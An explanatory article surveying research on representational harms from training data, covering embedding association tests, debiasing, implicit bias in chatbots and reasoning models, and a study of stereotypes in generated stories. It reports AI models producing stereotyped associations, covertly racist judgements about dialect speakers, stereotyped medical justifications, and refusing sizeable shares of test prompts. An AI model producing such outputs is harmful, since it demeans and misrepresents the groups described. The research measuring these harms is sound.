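# Representational harms from poor training data: stereotypes, spurious correlations and missing populations

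## What representational harm is and how training data cause it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers gather a large body of text, images or recordings, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until it reproduces the patterns in that data. Much of the data is about people, including their photographs, their medical scans and a great deal of writing about them by others. The model therefore learns a picture of different kinds of people, which can be false or insulting, or can leave a group out. Researchers use the term representational harm for harm that comes from how a system depicts, describes or omits a social group, apart from any resource the system gives or denies.

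### Representational and allocative harm

In the 2017 paper *The Problem with Bias*, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished representational harm from allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Crawford presented the distinction at a large machine-learning conference the same year. According to Gizmodo's (2017) report of the talk, her hypothetical example of allocative harm was a bank whose software keeps rejecting women's mortgage applications. For representational harm, she used a real case in which Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas. The label did not deny anyone a loan, but it repeated a slur with a long history.

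Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may hire somebody else. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford also argued that biases which cause representational harm are at the root of every allocative harm. Sweeney's finding does not establish such a general claim. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe a representational harm that occurs without an allocative one. Software rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, and the bank lends the money anyway, but the applicant is left with a lower opinion of themselves. They also suggest that research long favoured allocative harm because lost wages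 and refused loans are easier to count.

Some failures fit neither label neatly. A speech recogniser that makes more errors with one accent than another does not deny anyone a loan or stereotype anyone. Surveys such as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classify this separately as quality-of-service harm. But it often has the same origin in the data as representational harm, and sometimes the error itself wrongly describes the person. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of image-tagging systems that label female doctors as nurses.

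Representational harm is usually divided into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines all three by how a statement treats similarities and differences between people.

Stereotyping output ties a trait, role or behaviour to people because of the group they belong to. In Corvi and colleagues' analysis, it treats members of a group as similar to one another and different from everyone else, and it makes the trait a test of real membership. Their example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine, which implies that a masculine gay man is not really gay. Flattering generalisations are stereotypes too. Demeaning output presents a group as different and inferior without making the trait a test of membership, as when a sentence calls bisexual people messed up.

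Erasure treats people as the same despite a difference that matters to them, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. Under a broader definition, which is more useful for generated text and pictures, output erases a group when the group ought to appear but the output omits it, plays it down or replaces what is distinctive about it. The main difficulty is deciding when a group ought to appear, which is one reason Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) split the definition into six parts in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*.

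Researchers disagree about where the harm lies. Corvi and colleagues locate it in the entrenchment of unjust social hierarchies, and they count that effect as occurring as soon as a system produces a skewed output. Chien and Danks object that such definitions mostly assume the link between a skewed output and a worse society. They would measure changes in people's beliefs, stress and sense of their own options. The objection seems right, within limits, and it applies to most research in this field, which measures what models produce and seldom examines how the output affects people. Showing that data caused harm requires evidence of that effect as well as evidence that the data caused a stereotyped output.

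### Why an average favours large groups

Training works by repeated correction. The model receives an example and makes a guess: the next word of a sentence, say, or whether a scan shows pneumonia. The procedure compares the guess with the right answer, turns the mistake into a number, and adjusts the model slightly so that the number would have been smaller. Over a great many examples this drives down the average error across the dataset. If group 1 makes up a share α₁ of the data and the model's error on it is R₁, and so on for the other groups, then training reduces

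average error = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …

and each group's error counts in proportion to the group's size.

Suppose 95% of the training examples come from group A and 5% from group B. One model gets 2% of A's cases wrong and 30% of B's, so its average error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.4%. Another gets 1.5% of A's cases wrong and 35% of B's, for an average of 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 35, or about 3.2%. Training to minimize average error selects the second model, although it does worse on group B. One point of error on A counts as much as 19 points on B, so the half-point improvement on A outweighs any increase of less than 9.5 points on B. If the two groups counted equally, the averages would be 16% and 18.25%, and training would select the first model.

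In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for low error overall but high error for a small group. In their simplest example, each user wants one of two numbers, −1 or 1, but the system must give everyone the same answer. If the system minimises the average squared error, its answer is the mean, which is closer to the number the larger group wants. If it minimises the average absolute error, its answer is the median, which is exactly the number the larger group wants, however small that group's majority.

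The gap can also widen over time. People who get bad results stop using a product, so the next round of training has fewer examples of them and their results get worse. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. One group lost a few users through random fluctuations, and after 500 rounds of retraining it had almost none left. Because they assumed a rule for how quickly dissatisfied users quit, the simulation shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

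The arithmetic hurts group B only where one model cannot serve both groups well. If a large model can cut B's errors without affecting A's, the average improves, so training will push the model to do so. Group B may still suffer because 5% of the data is too little to learn from, or because the model has no spare capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) offers a theory of the capacity problem in which a model learns almost nothing from a small source of facts until that source's share of the data, or the model's size, crosses a threshold. The theory concerns facts and may not carry over unchanged to groups of people.

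Developers can choose another target, as methods that train for the worst-off group do, but the average is the default. Developers also report the average by default, so the move from 3.4% to 3.2% looks like progress. Only disaggregated evaluation, which reports a separate figure for each group, would show what happened to B.

### Five routes from data to harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) argues that "the data are biased", a common explanation for these harms, is too vague to act on. It gives two hypothetical examples. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés and gives women lower ratings. He adds more women's résumés, but nothing changes,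 because the ratings in his training data came from people who marked women down.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Three concern the data: who is included, what the world was like when the data were recorded, and how it was measured. The other four arise when developers build, test and deploy a model. For instance, compressing a model to save memory can widen gaps between groups, because a smaller model keeps the most frequent patterns. Each of the three data sources corresponds to a way that training data cause representational harm. The framework doesn't list spurious correlations or filtering separately, but both cause enough harm to need their own categories.

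A group is under-represented when the training data contain too few examples of it for the model to serve it as well as others. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did much worse on certain categories, including "bridegroom", when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Face analysis is the best-known case of under-representation, but it also affects speech and language models for dialects and small languages. The natural remedy is to add more examples, provided that their labels are sound.

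A group can appear often in training data and still be portrayed badly. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and they stress that it arises even when developers sample and measure the world perfectly. Adding more data of the same kind will not correct it. This bias causes the skewed word associations that models learn from web text, the stereotypes in machine-written stories, and the tendency of image generators to draw one sort of person for each profession.

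Researchers disagree about whether a model does harm when it accurately reproduces a skewed world. Chien and Danks argue that some unflattering associations are permissible. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy as it is, and removing the association could lead people to be given loans without the support they need. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, reply in effect that accuracy is the wrong test, because groups have no fixed boundary to be accurate about, their members disagree, and an accurate picture can help keep a group subordinate. Both arguments have force, and measuring a model cannot settle which one applies to a particular output, such as a picture of a nurse.

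**Biased labels.** Many models learn from examples labelled, for instance, "abusive" or "pneumonia". Each label is somebody's judgement or a stand-in for what the developer wants to know. Label bias means that the labels are wrong more often, or in a different way, for one group than for others. For example, a recorded diagnosis is a poor stand-in for disease in a group whose illnesses doctors tend to miss. Chest X-ray models learn from past readings and comment filters from people's ratings of abuse, so both can inherit such errors. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* that label errors in either the training data or the test data also distort measures of the gap between groups, especially for minority groups.

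A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it, so it fails on other data. Image taggers that describe women on snowboards as men rely on one. The clearest case is comment filters that treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, and the most worrying is chest X-ray models that use a patient's demographics as a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) reviews experiments by Hall and colleagues in which models relied on such patterns most when the group was easier to detect than the intended target.

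Before training a model, developers discard much of the data they collect, usually with automatic rules. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four such filters, itself began by dropping web documents with fewer than five sentences and fewer than ten words per sentence on average. Such a rule doesn't mention any group, but it could easily remove more writing by people who post in short bursts than by people who write articles.

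These causes often overlap. A group may be missing from generated text because the data had few examples of it to begin with, because the examples that mention it give it minor parts, or because filters removed its members' own writing.

### When to blame the data

A gap in a model's output does not prove a gap in its data, though the plausibility of all five routes makes that inference tempting. Bell and Sagun showed this with a picture-sorting task built from two sets of images of equal size, one easy (flowers against aquatic mammals) and one hard (medium-sized mammals against carnivores). They arranged the labels so that knowing which set a picture came from gave no clue to the answer. Their network eventually sorted every training picture correctly, but it did worse on new pictures from the hard set, and the gap was wider than when they trained a separate network on each set. They also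 found wider-than-expected gaps between racial groups in an age-guessing task and between households of different incomes in an object-recognition task.

A skew may also enter after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Alignment training then shapes the model's behavior, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 4,442 open choices, such as naming a random butterfly. The share of prompts on which a version gave the same answer at least 20 times in 30 rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end of training. Almost all of the increase was in answers that changed when the question was put in a different everyday setting. The share with answers that stayed the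 same rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so these more persistent preferences seem to come mostly from pretraining. A stereotype in a finished chatbot therefore need not come from the web, although naming a butterfly is different from describing a social group, and the pretrained version needed a different prompt format.

Changing the training data and observing how the output changes gives better evidence. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same open family. They took a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, edited the next batch of documents, resumed training, and compared the result with a copy trained on the unedited batch. To test for gender bias, they gave the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. They identified the professions for which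 the model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, then swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This reduced the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in both sizes of model, for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

That is about as direct as evidence gets in this field, but the retraining was brief and early, and the experiment does not establish that the change would last through the rest of training. It also does not show that pronouns are the only cause. In a companion experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents in which two linked names, such as Paris and France, appeared together. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, which suggests that these documents were only one of several causes.

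Researchers who can't retrain a model can instead compare models trained on different data, but those models usually differ in other ways too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which tries to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on models' cognitive biases, relies partly on two base models with different architectures because pretraining new ones was too expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes testing changes to pretraining data on very small models, which is cheaper. Its small training corpus has a similar mix of topics to that of BERT, an older and larger language model, but mentions Black and Muslim people much less, so results for those groups may transfer worst to larger models.

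The same standard of evidence applies to each of the cases above. A measured disparity is evidence only that the disparity exists. A matching skew in the training data makes the data a possible cause, but showing that they caused the disparity requires a test with an edited dataset or a fair comparison between models.

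## Word associations learned from web text

Many language programs of the 2010s represented each word by a word embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers computed from a large body of text. In 2016 two groups of researchers showed that popular embeddings contained stereotypes about gender and race. Because retraining embeddings takes little compute, other researchers could then test which documents the stereotypes came from, and few other cases have evidence as direct. Chatbots show similar associations, but their sources and their effects on the people concerned are much less certain.

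### How neighbouring words become associations

GloVe, one of the standard methods, starts by counting. A program goes through the text and records how often each word j appears near each word i, which gives a count X_ij. Training then gives every word two lists of numbers, w for the word itself and u for the word as a neighbour of others, and adjusts them so that, as nearly as possible,

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j = log X_ij

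The product w_i · u_j multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The terms b_i and c_j adjust for words that are common everywhere. Frequent pairs count more in the fit, up to a limit.

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words with similar neighbours get similar lists, even if they never appear together. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "male nurse", which is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers seldom mention a nurse's sex unless it surprises them. A simple count of word pairs would make nursing look like a man's job. Yet the embedding placed "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", because it draws on all the words that appear near each one. A stereotype can enter an embedding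 this way even if no sentence in the text states it.

"Closer" here refers to cosine similarity. For two lists p and q,

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

where |p| is the length of p, treated as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### The association test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test times people while they sort words using two keys. People sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces speed with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets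 of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose X is John and Paul, Y is Amy and Lisa, A is a set of career words and B a set of family words. If John's average similarity is 0.38 to the career words and 0.28 to the family words, his score is 0.10. Suppose Paul scores 0.06, Amy −0.08 and Lisa −0.04. The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, so d is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2.

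The test checks whether chance could explain such a result by dividing the same names into two equal sets in other ways and counting how often the difference is as large. Four names allow only six divisions, too few to rule out chance. The real career test used eight male and eight female names, which allow 12,870.

A large d can come from a tiny difference, because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate. If every score in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink too. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

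Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding already trained on 840 billion words of web text. Some associations were harmless, such as flowers being closer than insects to pleasant words (d = 1.50). But names typical of European Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81), and female words were closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06). The researchers also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and the embedding placed those names closer to pleasant words (1.50).

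Selective word choice is unlikely to explain these results, because the word lists came from earlier psychology studies. The researchers dropped some names, either because they were too rare in the text or to keep the sets equal in size. A second embedding, made from Google News articles by a different method, gave similar results. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropping "necessarily" from the title.

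The gender associations also followed real employment. Across 50 occupations, the correlation between how strongly the embedding associated an occupation's word with women and the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015 was 0.90, where the maximum is 1. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. A high correlation means that the embedding ranked the jobs in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that the gaps between them were the right size. Part of what looks like stereotype in an embedding is therefore a record of who does which job, which is the kind of association that Chien and Danks would sometimes permit. The finding about names and pleasantness can't be defended this way, because it doesn't correspond to any real-world statistic.

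Bolukbasi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through analogies. In many embeddings, taking the list of numbers for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gave "homemaker". This became the most famous example in the field, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the usual analogy procedure excludes words in the question, so it could not have returned "computer programmer".

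They also generated 150 word pairs related as "she" is to "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. For 29 pairs, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, at least half the workers judged the pair stereotyped. An occupation word's position between "she" and "he" had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings of how stereotyped the job was. This moderate correlation is well below the 0.90 for employment figures, though the two numbers come from different embeddings and lists of jobs. The training text was Google News, much of it written by professional journalists, so the stereotypes did not depend on the cruder parts of the web.

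### Which documents produce the association

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the cause of such associations in individual documents. They defined a document's contribution to bias as

contribution = d with the document − d without it

where the second term comes from an embedding trained on everything else. Calculating this exactly would mean retraining once for every document, which is hopeless for a large collection.

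Brunet and colleagues instead used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of dropping a piece of data without repeating the whole fit. Removing a document lowers certain entries in the table of counts by known amounts. They held u, b and c fixed and calculated how far each affected word's list w would move in response. Only the words in the association test affect d, so the calculation for each document is short, and the method can rank every document in a collection by how much it raises or lowers the score.

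They tried the method on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. To check its predictions, they removed sets of documents, retrained the embedding and compared the actual change in the score with the predicted one. They call the predictions extremely accurate, and *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes the agreement as remarkable.

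Like Nadkarni and colleagues' later edits to pretraining data, this experiment is direct evidence that the text caused the association. But it measures d for a particular word list, so it shares that measure's weaknesses, and Brunet and colleagues themselves found problems with the test. A plain report about an all-male physics department could also raise the score as much as an article claiming that women can't do physics, so deleting the highest-ranked documents might lower the score while removing accurate reporting.

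### Why debiasing left the stereotype in place

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to repair the embedding and leave the text alone. They took ten pairs such as she–he and daughter–son, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and found the single direction g that best captured the differences. From every word that ought to be neutral they removed the part that lay along g:

new w = w − (w · g) g

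They then rescaled the result to length 1 and moved neutral words to equal distances from both members of pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. The share of analogies that the crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this repair, which had seemed easy and nearly complete, left much of the gender information in the embedding. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair. They also trained a classifier on 1,000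 words and had it predict the original leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3%. Zhao and colleagues had built a different repair into the training of the embedding itself, and the classifier was right 96.5% of the time on that embedding.

The repair removes one of the embedding's 300 dimensions, so most distances between ordinary words stay the same. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could learn to favour men by using clusters like this, even without any gendered words.

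Some of the clustering doesn't come from stereotypes. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the two words would probably be neighbours even in a world without gender stereotypes. The 92.5% shows that gender was still easy to recover from an embedding that scored almost perfectly on the measure chosen by the people who debiased it, but not how much stereotyping survived. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, for instance between "receptionist" and "softball", but had no good way to tell how much of them was bias.

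### Chatbots that pass explicit tests

Large language models also turn words into lists of numbers, but companies often keep those lists private. Alignment training has made crude stereotypes rare in the models' answers. On a standard test whose questions don't give enough information to answer them, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that needs only prompts.

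In one test, eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three Llama 2 chat models, had to write one of two names or group labels next to each word in a list. The score is the sum of the shares of stereotyped choices in each half of the list, minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1 and random choices would average 0. In one run GPT-4 wrote "boy" next to five of seven science subjects and "girl" next to five of seven arts and humanities subjects, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Over more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more of it.

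Bai and colleagues then tested the models' decisions by having them write short profiles of two people and assign each person a role. After describing a married couple called Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to put Julia in charge of a workshop on weddings and Ben in charge of one on management. It also tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The decisions were less biased than the word lists. The models refused to answer in about a fifth of the decision tests.

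Bai and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their results can't separate associations learned in pretraining from any that alignment training added. The test format also raises doubt, because the models had to label every word and could not answer "neither". Many of the word lists come from well-known psychology experiments that web text must describe many times, so a model could be completing a test that appeared in its training data.

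*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, 2024) avoided part of this problem by using prompts that did not mention race. The researchers gave language models matched texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the person who had written or said them. The models linked the African American dialect to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were more likely to convict its speakers and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, newer models gave much more favourable answers. That gap is hard to explain as the completion of a familiar word list, and it suggests that alignment training had mainly changed how the models respond when somebody names the group.

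### Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of this text much as psychologists measure reaction time. They told a model to assign men to "career" and women to "family", or the reverse, then gave it a name such as Steve and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in its reasoning. They ran ten of these tests on five models, with 12,920 requests to each of the three largest.

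OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight. The effect also appeared for flowers and insects, so it does not by itself indicate prejudice. These models seem to use more tokens for any unusual pairing, including those that go against a stereotype.

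Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, used more tokens for the stereotyped instruction on race and gender, and it refused 21% of all requests. About 16% of its reasoning texts contained the abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test, which supports the worry that models recognise these experiments. Claude made 84% of its refusals when the pairing fitted the stereotype, whereas o3-mini made 85% of its refusals when the pairing did not.

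Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning changes a model's answer, which token counts do not show. They used Bai and colleagues' word lists, with 15 stereotypes and 50 runs of each. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, ran the same kind of test with 24 sets of medical words, such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" for patients of different races. The average scores were as follows.

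| Source | Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apsel and Jones | Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning off and on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Apsel and Jones | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Apsel and Jones | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Apsel and Jones | Llama 3.3 70B, with and without a request to reason | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.47 | 0.32 |

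The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in much besides reasoning. The researchers made the same single-model comparison with Gemini and found no significant change, so reasoning alone can't be what lowered Claude's score.

Jia and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias, and they call the hope of such a reduction an illusion, although average bias in their own results fell by about a third. The reasoning texts are more troubling than the averages because DeepSeek-Reasoner often justified a stereotyped choice with a plausible medical argument, for instance that a group had historically been less compliant.

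A third study seems to contradict Apsel and Jones more sharply. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of American patients with 18 diseases, then compared the patients' race and sex with published statistics. For the median disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study found that it was 15 points too high with GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model.

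But Docking and colleagues did not switch reasoning on and off, and they took the GPT-4 figure from that earlier study instead of rerunning the model. They also measured something different, since a model that makes nearly every patient with sarcoidosis Black may be describing a typical case each time rather than reflecting the whole patient population. In a sample of 20 reasoning texts, DeepSeek-R1 chose the patient's race on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures.

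The findings of the three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near negative or positive words. Reasoning did not weaken those associations in any model, so it probably doesn't erase what a model has learned from text. More likely, reasoning lets some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in alignment training, and this works best when the task looks like a test of prejudice. A request to describe a patient with lupus doesn't look like one, and reasoning may even lead the model to use the association there. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the differences between companies are so large that the results may not apply to newer models.

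### From a score to behaviour in use

During the word embedding era, researchers mostly argued from examples. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagined a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is, which would score a review lower if the actors had African American names. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined someone searching for a computer science student and a search engine ranking John's web page above Mary's, though the pages were identical except for the names. Both results follow from the arithmetic, but neither was observed in a product in use.

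In Jia and colleagues' study of chatbots, about 66% of valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. But the categories with the strongest associations did not have the most biased decisions. Socioeconomic status had a high average association score (0.56) but the lowest decision bias of the six categories (0.12, where 0 is unbiased). On health insurance, the association was as strong as the test allows, yet GPT-4o's decisions went slightly against the stereotype. Religion had a weak association (0.18) and the highest decision bias (0.40), partly because models often rejected patients' requests for religious accommodations such as special diets.

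The statistics in the body of the paper show that stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory choices, although the abstract reports the opposite. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, so a one-point rise in the association score went with about 18 times lower odds of a stereotyped decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that blatant associations trigger safety training while subtle ones do not. This after-the-fact explanation may be right, but it makes the association score a poor guide to how a model will treat a patient.

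The score is also easy to change, since a single instruction to be fair lowered GPT-4o's average by 0.26. Users seldom add such an instruction, so developers who added one only to pass an audit would learn little about ordinary use. Psychologists have long argued over whether people's scores on bias tests predict their behavior. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a study in which scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively people behaved in a laboratory.

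A word-association score is best used as a reason to look further. Jia and colleagues did this in a supplementary check by changing the demographic labels in real, anonymised hospital case reports and examining GPT-4o's clinical recommendations. They report a "90% bias rate". Others need to replicate the figure, but the design is right because only the patient's group changes and the outcome is advice a doctor might follow.

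## Stereotypes in stories written by 23 current models

People seldom ask a chatbot to pair names with words, but they often ask it for a story. If the request doesn't specify the main character's job, income or religion, the model must invent any of these details the story needs. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined such details in about 650,000 stories by 23 models from ten companies. It found stereotypes in every model's stories, although the best models now score almost perfectly on multiple-choice tests of bias.

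Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so stands to gain if standard tests are found to miss problems. The authors released the stories, ratings and code, so other researchers can check the counts.

### How the study counts stereotypes

Each prompt fixes one trait of the main character and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 traits, which belong to 19 attributes such as age, religion and income level, with 36 situations to make 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material by hand, so the prompts exist in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Every model wrote one story of about 200 words for every prompt. Three language models then each recorded the main character's value for all 19 attributes in every story.

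For each pair of traits the researchers calculated the lift, which compares how often trait b appears when the prompt fixes trait a with how often b appears overall:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

Suppose the prompts fix the character's religion. If a model makes 12% of the characters from one religion bankers, and 4% of the characters from all religions together, the lift is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3. A lift of 1 would mean that bankers were as common among that religion's characters as overall. The researchers kept a pair only if its lift was at least 2 and a statistical test, corrected for the large number of pairs, made chance an unlikely explanation. A high lift doesn't mean that most characters fit the stereotype, since 88% of the characters from the religion in this example are not bankers.

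P(b) comes from the model's own stories, not the real world. If a model gave nearly every character a comfortable city life regardless of the prompt, lift would not show it. Lift could also miss a general shortage of female characters.

The threshold is also harder to reach for attributes with few values. Every value appears in the same number of prompts, so for an attribute with k values, P(b) is roughly the average of P(b given a) across those values. It can't be smaller than P(b given a) / k for any one value, so the lift can't exceed k. For example, if an attribute has three values and a model makes 15% of characters with the first value secretaries, but 5% of those with each of the others, the average is 8.3% and the lift for the first value is only 1.8. The study would not count this threefold difference, which most readers would call a stereotype.

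Lift does not measure whether an association is harmful. Old characters are often retired, for example, and people don't generally object to that. To avoid imposing their own judgement, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom and showed each of them 50 pairs. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that a pair reinforces a harmful stereotype. They separately judged whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. About eight people rated each pair, and the researchers called it harmful if the median rating was 4 or more.

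### What the models wrote

About 15% of the 1,580 distinct associations in the stories were harmful by this standard. A typical model produced around 200 harmless associations, while the number of harmful ones ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. These counts do not reflect how many stories contained each association or how strong it was, since a pair with a lift of 2 counts as much as a pair with a lift of 10. Gemini 3 Flash therefore does not necessarily write the most stereotyped fiction.

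All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Twelve put Jewish characters in finance, and ten made wealthy characters Jewish. A Jewish banker is an ordinary enough character, so a reader could go through dozens of these stories without finding an offensive sentence, and would see the pattern only by counting characters across them.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that rank higher on a public leaderboard even showed a weak tendency to produce more harmful associations. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Mistral's models produced somewhat fewer than Google's and Alibaba's, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

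Le Jeune and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that asked for diverse and inclusive characters and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Asking for diversity made little difference. Forbidding stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but it also reduced associations in general, so part of its effect may have been to make characters less predictable in every respect.

The 23 models also did the rating task given to the British participants, and the two groups' average ratings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.62). But the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, employment, age and religion, and slightly overrated it for gender. Income, education and employment are also among the attributes that produced the most harmful associations, so a model screening its own stories would underrate some of the most harmful stereotypes in them.

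### Stereotypes that change with the prompt language

A model that links two traits in one language often doesn't link them in another. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, while harmless ones were more widespread. English prompts tended to produce characters who were poorly educated Latin American immigrants, while illiterate villagers appeared almost exclusively in stories written in languages with ties to developing countries. Some associations appeared in all ten languages, including women with administrative jobs and disability with poverty.

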